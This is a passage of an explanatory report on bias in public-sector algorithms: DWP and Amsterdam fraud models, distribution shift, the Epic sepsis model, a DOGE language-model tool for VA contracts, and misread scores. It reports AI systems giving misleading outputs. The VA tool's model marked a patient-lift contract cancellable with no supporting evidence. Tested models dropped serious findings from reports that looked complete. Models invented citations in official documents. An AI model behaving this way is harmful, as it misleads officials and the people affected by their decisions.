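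In July 2025 DWP published figures for requests made in the year to March 2025. It calculated how likely the model was to refer each group to staff, relative to a comparison group, and how likely those referrals were to be correct. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
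| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 55 to 65 were nearly three times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were little more than half as likely to be right. For people over 65 the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for older claimants and decided to retrain it, but saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. It also argued that because fraudsters lie about their circumstances, false claims can resemble the honest claims of some group. That could explain why a group is referred more often, but it doesn't by itself explain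 why a smaller share of its referrals are right.

Whether the nationality figures show bias depends on the standard of fairness, as it did for COMPAS. A referral was about equally likely to be right for UK and non-UK nationals, which satisfies predictive parity. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so the share of their requests that it wrongly referred was about 2.3 times as high. That would have failed Amsterdam's standard. DWP listed the mismatch among its reasons for retraining the model. The IMA, a British watchdog for citizens' rights, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter without further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

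DWP's reading of the last two rows is less convincing. It called the results for couples and for people reporting an illness "good" because both ratios were below 1, but it ignored how far below 1 they were. The model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, though referrals of couples were right only about a quarter as often. DWP's own principle is that referrals should match the amount of fraud in a group, and by that standard the model refers too many couples.

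In all these ratios, a referral counts as correct if staff refused the advance, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant improves the model's record. To guard against this, DWP hides from staff both the risk score and the fact that the model made the referral, and mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated as low-risk. DWP found the model 2.9 times as good as random selection at picking out fraud, but even if one request in ten were fraudulent, 71 of every 100 referrals would still be wrong. The delay to an honest claimant is usually short, with a median of one day if staff approve the request. The model's direct savings are also small. DWP told members of Parliament that they came to less than £5 million in three years, though it credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud.

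The advances model is unlikely to remain the only one, since the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four more in development and testing. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review, with staff making every decision. In October, a member of Parliament had asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. The report and the reply can both be true if a review isn't an investigation, though the difference may matter little to a claimant who has to gather documents for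 a review.

The new model could easily repeat the two districts' mistake. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* describes a system for these reviews that would learn from historical cases and that DWP admitted was biased. DWP aims the reviews at claims it already considers at risk of being wrong, and in 2024–25 staff found errors in 20 percent of those they reviewed, fewer than DWP had expected. If the training data consist only of such claims, the model will learn little about errors in claims nobody suspected, which a random sample would include.

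### How far the remedies go

Collecting more data is the right remedy when a dataset leaves people out, but often not for other errors. Ten more years of records from the Northside inspectors would make the model more confident without making it more accurate. That office needs records gathered in a different way, ideally from random checks. Most of the people checked will be honest, so an official who has promised fewer needless investigations may find the checks hard to defend. DWP's random sample suggests that the burden is bearable, at least where a check takes a day. In principle, the same sample could also help DWP estimate the base rate it told Parliament it could not give exactly.

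Reweighting costs less because it uses data the developer already has. Suresh and Guttag think that over- or under-sampling some cases may counter historical bias, but they expect it to do little about a badly measured label. That may be part of what went wrong in Amsterdam, where the developers changed how much each past judgement counted but kept the judgements themselves. Reweighting for one group can also hurt another. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the gap widened after the developers corrected for nationality. The city hadn't checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women.

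A better target helps more when one exists, as the healthcare study suggests. Hospitals record chronic conditions, so a developer can train a model to predict those instead of cost. Welfare offices have no equally good record of who is honest. The closest substitute is probably the results of thorough investigations of randomly chosen people, corrected for successful appeals. Smart Check learned at least partly from investigators' first suspicions, which are a much worse target.

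The disparities in Amsterdam and at DWP are known only because audits compared results by group, although audits do not correct the disparities they find. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. These audits require data on who belongs to which group. DWP asks claimants about protected characteristics such as race and disability, but too few of the claimants its model referred had answered, so age was the only protected characteristic it could analyse. Developers who avoid collecting sensitive data in order to be fair may make it impossible to check whether their models are fair. If the officials who supplied the training labels also supply the audit's correct answers, the audit will miss any errors that appear in both.

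Some people conclude that welfare offices shouldn't use such models at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, argued in 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. This is partly a value judgement, but the low fraud rate gives it some support.

### Biased officials as the benchmark

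Defenders of these systems object that the alternative to a biased model is usually a biased official. Amsterdam provides the best evidence for this because the city, unusually, also tested its caseworkers. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", along with its biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people.

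The objection is right that a model should be compared with the staff it replaces. If its mistakes are fewer and more evenly spread than theirs, it is an improvement even if it is biased, and an agency that rejects it for that bias may leave applicants worse off. But someone has to measure the mistakes of both, and few agencies have done so. Smart Check did not meet this standard in its pilot. It led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them, and its wrong flags fell disproportionately on the same groups as theirs had. The city couldn't compare the size of the two biases in the pilot because the model had already replaced the caseworkers' screening.

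A model that learns from officials' decisions can copy the prejudices they share while losing the differences between them that sometimes protect people. An applicant whom one caseworker distrusts might get a fair hearing from the next, whereas a model gives her the same score each time. That consistency also makes a model easier to test and correct than a hundred caseworkers, which is a serious argument for using one, provided the agency does the testing.

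Besides using a model or relying on its present staff, an office could check fewer people, choose them at random, or spend the money on helping applicants fill in the forms correctly. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the Smart Check money could have paid for more staff to contact the people the city was trying to reach. If an office wants a model because its caseworkers are biased, it also has a reason to address their bias directly. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

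## Use outside the setting a system was built and tested for

Even a model trained on accurate and complete records can make systematic mistakes when a deployer uses it on different people or for a different job. Accuracy is always measured on a particular set of cases, and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes that predictions often get worse once a model goes into use.

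### What counts as intended use

A full statement of intended use gives a purpose, a population and conditions. For example, a system might be intended to pick out new housing-support claims for a phone call, in a large city, using income data less than a month old. The developer must also have tested the system for that use. Danks and London point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that developers often leave these limits unstated. The AI Act defines intended purpose in its own way, which affects legal duties, but an engineer can start from what the developer tested.

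A deployer can take a system outside its intended use by changing the people it is used on or the conditions it is used in. Danks and London give the example of a healthcare system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The clinic's patients are different, and the system may also depend on staff and equipment that the clinic doesn't have. The conditions alone can also change, as when police run face-matching software on blurred street footage after its developer tested it on posed portraits.

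A deployer can also use a system on the same people for a new purpose, as courts did when they moved COMPAS from planning supervision to sentencing. The prediction may cover too little of what the new decision depends on, and a new accuracy test would not reveal this if the error rates stayed the same. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that a risk score is relevant to keeping dangerous people off the streets, which is only one of at least seven recognised reasons for punishment. The harm from a mistake changes too. A threshold that is reasonable when a flag leads to a phone call may be much too low when a flag stops someone's rent money.

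### Three ways the cases can change

Statisticians describe a change in people or conditions in terms of x, the information the system has about a case, such as income and job history, and y, the outcome, such as whether the claim is fraudulent. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three forms of shift by what changes and what stays fixed.

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
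|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | More self-employed people apply, and they commit fraud as often as self-employed people did before |
| Prior probability shift | P(y), the base rate | P(x given y) | Fraud becomes rarer, but fraudulent and honest claims each look as they did before |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the relation between input and outcome | P(x) | New rules let claimants earn more, so some claims that used to count as fraud are now legal |

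Under covariate shift, the pattern the model was trained to learn still holds, but the model may have learned it badly for cases it rarely saw. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and deployed at night, when brightness and contrast differ. Under prior probability shift, the model can still rank cases correctly, but its scores are all too high or all too low. Someone who knows the new base rate can correct them with arithmetic.

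Concept shift is harder to repair because the pattern the system learned is out of date, and the developer needs newly labelled cases. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software tool for comparing datasets, gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When hospitals switch diagnostic criteria, a patient who counted as having sepsis under the old criteria may not under the new ones.

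When a system is moved to a new setting, more than one of these forms of change usually occurs. In Carol Dunmore's seaside town, the inputs differed from the city's because more people changed jobs often, and the relation between input and outcome differed because a job change was weaker evidence of fraud. Correcting the scores only for the town's base rate would still have left her score too high.

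### Why a lower base rate makes flags less reliable

A change in the base rate can do a lot of damage even if nothing else changes. Suppose a tool catches 90 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. Its developer tested it on claims that investigators had already picked out as suspicious, 10 percent of which were fraudulent, and about two-thirds of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. An office then runs it on all its ordinary claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, and only about 15 percent of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

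Let p be the base rate, s the share of fraudulent claims the tool flags, and f the share of honest claims it flags. Correct flags make up p × s of all claims and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × f, so:

share of flags that are correct = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

| | Preselected files | Ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
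| Honest claims flagged | 4,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 15% |

The number of wrong flags barely changes, because most claims are honest in both groups, but the number of correct flags falls by nine-tenths because there is much less fraud to find. A caseworker who learned from the preselected files that two in three flags are correct, and who still trusts them at that rate, would be wrong about most of the people flagged.

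The same result is easier to remember as odds. The tool is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (90 percent against 5 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. Among the preselected files, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:1. Among ordinary claims, they rise from 1:99 to only about 1:5.5. For two in three flags to be correct among ordinary claims too, while still catching 90 percent of the fraud, the developer would have to cut the share of honest claims wrongly flagged from 5 percent to about 0.45 percent.

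The example assumes that both error rates stay the same in the new setting, which is probably too pessimistic. The tool may wrongly flag fewer than 5 percent of ordinary claimants, because they resemble fraudsters less than honest people with suspicious-looking files do. But the office can learn the actual rate only by checking some of its own claims.

### Telling misplaced use from bad training data

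As with the self-driving car in Britain, whether this is transfer context bias or training data bias depends on what the developer intended. If the manual limits the tool to preselected files, this is transfer context bias, because the office used the tool outside its intended setting. If the developer sold it for all claims, this is training data bias, because the developer sampled the wrong population. When nobody wrote down the intended use, the developer's tests are probably the best evidence of it.

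It can be hard to tell whether a system is being used outside its original setting when it stays in the same place but conditions there change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

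Slower changes have a similar effect. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 to patients admitted in 2017–2019. Among 100 such patients, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

In both examples, the developer sampled the right population and the hospital kept the system where it was. Transfer context bias still seems the better label, because intended use includes conditions, and the conditions had changed. The old records were sound when the developer collected them, and the hospital was in the best position to notice that they no longer matched current conditions. The records could also be called a training data problem, and newer ones would help. If a developer sells regular updates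 as part of the product, more of the responsibility falls on the developer.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model that Michigan paused. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, had released it in 2018 to warn staff about patients likely to develop sepsis. In 2021, researchers at Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

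The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18 percent of stays and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. An alert could have helped most when clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, but the model picked out only 183 such patients, 7 percent of those with sepsis.

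University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to what the model had learned to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from patients whom a clinician had already begun to treat. By these criteria, only 12 percent of the alerts were correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one.

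This was therefore largely training data bias, since Epic meant the model for hospitals in general and trained it on a poor proxy. Its performance also depended on the setting. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reviews outside tests in which the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on someone else's test could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would perform on its own patients.

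Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

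| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, though most of its flags were still wrong. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a smaller share of correct flags than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds don't transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

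Besides adding local tuning, Epic had changed the type of model and the outcome it predicted, so the improvement can't all be credited to tuning. Wong and colleagues had no untuned version to compare with the new one, and their study wasn't designed to show whether the model saved lives. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology reporter, that the company already advises customers to validate and customise such tools locally. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

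### The portability trap

Tools that assess fraud, merit or dangerousness may be harder to move to a new setting than tools that detect sepsis. Sepsis is roughly the same illness in every hospital, while fraud, merit and dangerousness depend more on local rules and on what people think is fair. Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for designers' failure to understand that a tool made for one social context may mislead or do harm in another.

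They argue that programmers learn to admire code that others can reuse anywhere, and that machine learning encourages this by sorting problems by type of task. The same classification software can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. But a designer who wants the result to be fair must make assumptions that hold in only some of these settings. An employer may not mind if software wrongly lets a weak candidate through to an interview, because the interview is a second check. A court should mind a great deal if software wrongly labels someone dangerous, because that person may stay in jail. Once the designer has built such facts into a system, it suits only that setting.

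Selbst and colleagues compare this to Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people there metered and paid for electricity, and the equipment failed.

They also doubt that statistical descriptions of shift, which cover only inputs and outcomes, can capture such differences. Two welfare offices could have identical claims and fraud, but one might phone claimants before acting on a flag while the other stops their payments immediately. Comparing the offices' datasets would not reveal this difference, though it matters more to claimants than a few points of accuracy.

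The argument is conceptual, and its suggestion that moving a system will almost always undo its fairness is probably too strong. Courts in neighbouring counties may share laws, procedures and a population, and a careful deployer can check whether they do. The argument is strongest where people in two places want different things from the same tool, because more local data will not resolve a disagreement about the tool's purpose.

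### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In early 2025 an order from President Trump gave the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, 30 days to review its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative, wrote a tool to help with the review. He had no background in health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged, and asked half a dozen experts in AI and procurement to examine them.

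Lavingia used older general-purpose language models from OpenAI that the VA already had under contract. The tool gave a model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. It first prompted the model to extract details such as the contract's total value, then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. The prompts included an instruction to spare work that directly supported patient care, but no explanation of how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires.

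The first pass put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Correct values were available in public databases. The second pass flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including internet service for VA offices and a core part of the department's purchasing system. In one case described in ProPublica's analysis of the instructions, the model found none of the details it had searched for but still labeled the contract "munchable", on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

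Some of the errors came from DOGE's instructions, which listed tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over. The model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason, although the VA had a hiring freeze. Lavingia had added clarifications after earlier runs, but ProPublica found that the ones made in response to errors covered only contracts the model had failed to flag, so it seems nobody changed the instructions to stop it from flagging too many.

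The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before any cancellation. Lavingia said that staff had corrected the values that were wrong and that no contract ended without human review. He also told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

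How much harm the tool did is uncertain. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, but the VA might have cancelled any of these without the tool. In September 2026 the VA's inspector general reported on the wider campaign. The VA had ended 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, and officials said this had no negative impact, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). The cancelled work was worth about $1.1 billion, compared with the $120.9 billion the VA had first reported, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026).

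These totals don't show how many cancellations began with the tool, but they suggest that the VA kept most of the contracts it considered cancelling. Careful review was difficult, however. According to Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, the VA generally followed the rules for ending contracts, but some staff had only hours for hundreds of reviews.

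### Whether a general-purpose model has an intended use

One could object to calling the VA tool misplaced because OpenAI sells its language models for almost any task that involves text, and reading a contract is such a task. On this view, no deployer can take a model intended for everything outside its intended use, so transfer context bias applies only to older, narrower systems.

But Lavingia's instructions, the 10,000-character limit and the list he gave to staff turned the model into a system with a narrow purpose, and in building it he did part of a developer's job. A deployer can define the intended use of such a system by specifying which contracts it will judge, what counts as essential and how many mistakes are acceptable, and can then test locally whether the system meets that specification. At the VA, experienced purchasing staff could have judged a few hundred contracts themselves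 and compared their answers with the model's. Even a quick look at the results might have raised questions about the 1,100 contracts listed at exactly $34 million each.

The developer's tests can't replace a local one. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a model's error, even if small in one set of tests, need not stay small in a deployment where the same stakes are presented differently. An agency could check for this by asking the model which contracts to keep, then which of the same contracts to cancel, and seeing whether the answers agree.

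Better models would avoid some of the VA tool's mistakes. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI already had models that could take in more than 50 times as much text, and a model that read the whole ceiling-lift contract would have found that it described the lifts as critical safety devices. But no model could have learned about the hiring freeze from the contract. General-purpose models may make it more likely that such information is left out. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) warns that when one model is used in many fields, its users are more tempted to save money by leaving out the experts who know what data to use and when an output looks wrong.

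The reply works less well for an office assistant that staff may ask about anything, because no specification can list all its tasks and a test covers only the tasks somebody thought of. The agency can still name a few uses that need their own test first, such as advising on whether to stop a payment, and let staff use the assistant freely for routine drafting.

### Local tests, monitoring and limits on use

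The safest local test is a silent one, in which the system scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. The researchers first trained the model on about 250,000 past cases from these hospitals, then ran it silently for more than five months before deciding whether to use it. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis the researchers used. An agency that tests a fraud model would likewise need to decide beforehand what counts as fraud, or it could pick the definition that makes the model look best.

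Some local tests take little work. If the office in the base-rate example investigated 100 randomly chosen flags, it would find about 15 correct ones, give or take seven, which is enough to show that the 67 percent from the developer's test did not apply. Measuring how much fraud the tool misses is much harder. Only about 100 of the 94,150 claims it doesn't flag are fraudulent, so investigators would have to check more than 9,000 to find ten. Offices will therefore usually know far more about their wrong flags than about the fraud they overlook.

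A system that performed well in testing can also become less accurate over time, so deployers need to keep monitoring it. From the first day, an office can compare new inputs with the training data, but this may miss a change in how inputs relate to fraud, which shows up only once investigators establish the outcomes. *dashi* recommends monitoring each site separately, since a combined average can hide errors at one site. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance during their five-month study, but that is too short to rule out changes that build up over a decade.

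Monitoring gets harder once people act on the outputs. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, so the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution, but they were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates at their sites stayed close to past levels. Welfare offices can partly avoid the problem with blind checks of randomly chosen low-risk claims, as DWP does.

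When a test or monitoring reveals a problem, the deployer can adjust the scores for the local base rate, choose a new threshold or retrain the model on local cases. More sophisticated methods, which try to keep a model accurate in new settings, have been less successful. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* cites one study in which several of them failed to improve predictions across hospitals and another in which they failed to do so across years. Small agencies with few cases of their own may have too little data for any of these methods, and it may be sensible for them not to use the system.

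Danks and London suggest restricting a system to the uses it can handle. Such limits are weak when they are only written down. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis cited a COMPAS score despite the warning printed in the report. A limit built into the software is harder to ignore. For example, a fraud tool could refuse to score a type of claim that its developer never tested.

Restricting when a system is used also has drawbacks, which can vary by site. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its second model's scores during a patient's first hour if a basic blood count isn't available yet, because early scores are unreliable without one. This left about 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan without a usable prediction, so those patients depended entirely on staff to notice that they were ill.

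## Misreading what an output means

An AI system's output can cause harm when the operator misreads it, even if the developer trained the system on sound records and the deployer uses it in the setting where the developer tested it. Carol Dunmore's caseworker misread a rank of 0.97 as a 97 percent chance that Dunmore was lying.

### Misreading and over-reliance

UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces interpretation bias to a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. It gives the example of a weapon that fires on any ship crossing a certain line. A commander who mistakenly believes the weapon can distinguish enemies from friends will be surprised when it works as designed, firing on a friendly ship that crosses the line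 but not on a hostile one just outside it.

Over-reliance differs from misreading in that the operator understands the output but trusts it too much. Both can lead to the same action, so telling them apart requires knowing what the operator believes. Suppose a caseworker sees a red "high risk" banner and stops the payment as if the claimant were guilty. In the earlier example of a fraud tool running on ordinary claims, only about 15 of every 100 flags were correct. If the caseworker thinks nearly all flagged claimants are fraudsters, she has misread the banner. If she knows the figure is about 15 in 100 and still stops the payment without opening the file, she has relied on the flag too much. If she knows the figure but her manager has told her to stop every flagged payment, the fault lies in the office's rule rather than in misreading or over-reliance.

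Many caseworkers will never have thought about how often the flags are wrong, and may have only a vague idea that "high risk" means something is wrong with the claim. This is closer to misreading, because a plain sentence on the screen could correct it. That sentence would do little for someone who already knows how often the flags are wrong.

### Scores, group rates and flags

A score between 0 and 1 may be a rank rather than a probability. Suppose 800 of the 40,000 old claims behind Carol's score, or 2 percent, were fraudulent. If the score is a rank, 0.97 or more puts a claim in the top 3 percent, a group of 1,200. Even if the model had ranked every fraudulent claim above every honest one, only 800 of those 1,200 claims, or 67 percent, would be fraudulent. A real model would do worse. If 240 of the fraudulent claims were in the top group, the figure would be 20 percent. The share of fraud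 in a top-ranked group can't exceed the overall fraud rate divided by the group's share of all claims, so when fraud is rare, a claim can rank very high and still have a fairly low probability of fraud.

Some scores are estimates of probability, but the number alone doesn't show whether a given score is one. An office can check by taking past cases that scored about 0.7 and seeing whether about 70 percent of them had the property in question.

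Operators can also be wrong about which outcome a score predicts. UNIDIR describes people who read recidivism scores as the likelihood of another crime, when the tools predicted another arrest, so they did not adjust for what they knew about uneven policing. The earlier discussion of COMPAS treated the gap between arrests and crime as measurement bias. That term is right if the developer presents an arrest prediction as a crime prediction, but if the developer explains the difference and a judge overlooks it, the judge has misread the score.

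Even a correct probability describes a group. If 20 of every 100 people with Carol's score had committed fraud, 20 percent would be a reasonable estimate for someone who knew nothing else about her. But the caseworker can look at her payslips and phone her employers, and once they confirm her income, the group rate is no longer a good estimate for her. The caseworker might also count the same evidence twice, by taking the irregular pay in Carol's file as confirmation of a score that the irregular pay helped raise.

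A flag gives less information than a score, since it shows only that the case passed a threshold somebody chose. If the office hires more investigators and lowers its threshold, more claimants become "high risk" although nothing about them has changed. A flag is therefore a reason to start an investigation, but an official who later finds "flagged for fraud" in an old file can easily mistake it for the result of one. People can misread face-matching results in a similar way.

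### When a system reports nothing

Operators can also misread the absence of a warning. In the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model, 7 percent of hospital stays involved sepsis. The published figures imply that between 5 and 6 percent of stays without an alert also involved it. A nurse who took the lack of an alert as an all-clear would have been relying on a drop in risk of only one or two percentage points. Likewise, DWP's tool for urgent messages may miss a desperate message written in unusual language.

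What it means when a language model omits something also depends on what the model was asked to do. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether narrow instructions lead models to leave out dangers they can recognise. The main experiment used 64 written radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule, which the model had to assess, and a serious finding that the narrower instructions did not mention, such as air trapped around a lung under pressure. Four models received each scenario under three different instructions, and two of the four also judged whether each answer reported the serious finding.

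| Model | "All clinically significant findings" | "A detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Only the nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The last column is the least worrying, because the models were following an instruction to mention nothing else. But a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule has not told the model to leave out a collapsing lung. The models completed the work-up in 91 percent of cases, so most of the reports would have looked like good work.

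Shin ran a smaller version with 24 scenarios on three leading models. Under the two narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the serious finding in 83 to 96 percent of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9 percent. GPT-5 never did, though Shin had only nine usable comparisons for the work-up instruction. The gap is therefore avoidable, but using a more capable model doesn't necessarily close it.

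The scenarios were artificial, and no radiologist graded the answers. Shin ran the tests in June 2026, so newer models may behave differently. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to other work, but the general problem probably will, especially where one person writes the instruction and another reads the answer. For example, a supplier might set up a tool to summarise the income details in claimants' letters. A caseworker who has never seen that instruction could read a tidy summary and not learn that the letter also mentioned an eviction.

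### Invented sources in official documents

A language model can write a reference the same way it writes any other sentence, so it may cite an article that does not exist, with plausible authors, a real journal and a likely year. People used to library catalogues and search engines may assume that the system looked the reference up. Some tools do search before they answer, but the answer is still generated text and may not match what the search found.

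South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it in late April because its reference list contained "various fictitious sources", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Scroll.in reports that AI had invented at least six of the 67 sources. According to African Insider, the news site News24 had exposed the problem, and his department at first said it did not affect the policy's substance. Malatsi thought staff had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them. Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) includes a statement in which he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

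In August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked new conditions that the US Department of Health and Human Services had set for teen pregnancy prevention grants. Of seven articles the department cited in the grant documents, two appeared to be entirely made up and three others were not in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but this is an inference and doesn't prove that anyone used AI. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) notes that the ruling did not restore the grants the department had cancelled in June.

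The cause is disputed in an Australian case. Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) reports that The Guardian found six faulty citations in a government-commissioned report on age-verification technology. The British organisation behind the report first denied any use of AI, then admitted using it to reword and shorten paragraphs, but still denies that AI produced the citations. The report supported Australia's social media ban for children under 16, but the citations can't have caused the ban because Parliament had passed it months before the report came out.

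Consultants and lawyers have made similar mistakes. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (Raw Story, November 2026) reported that the US Justice Department's ethics office had found that two of the department's lawyers had broken professional rules by misusing AI. One had also made false statements to a court about it.

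These cases don't show how often today's leading models produce false references, because reporters and opposing lawyers tend to check documents they already suspect, and errors corrected before release don't make the news. Even a low rate matters in a long document. If 1 percent of generated references were false, independently of one another, a list of 67 would have about an even chance of containing at least one. At 3 percent, the chance would be 87 percent. An agency could estimate the rate for its own work by generating 100 references of the kind it needs and looking up each one. Even if all 100 were real, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

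### The West Midlands football match

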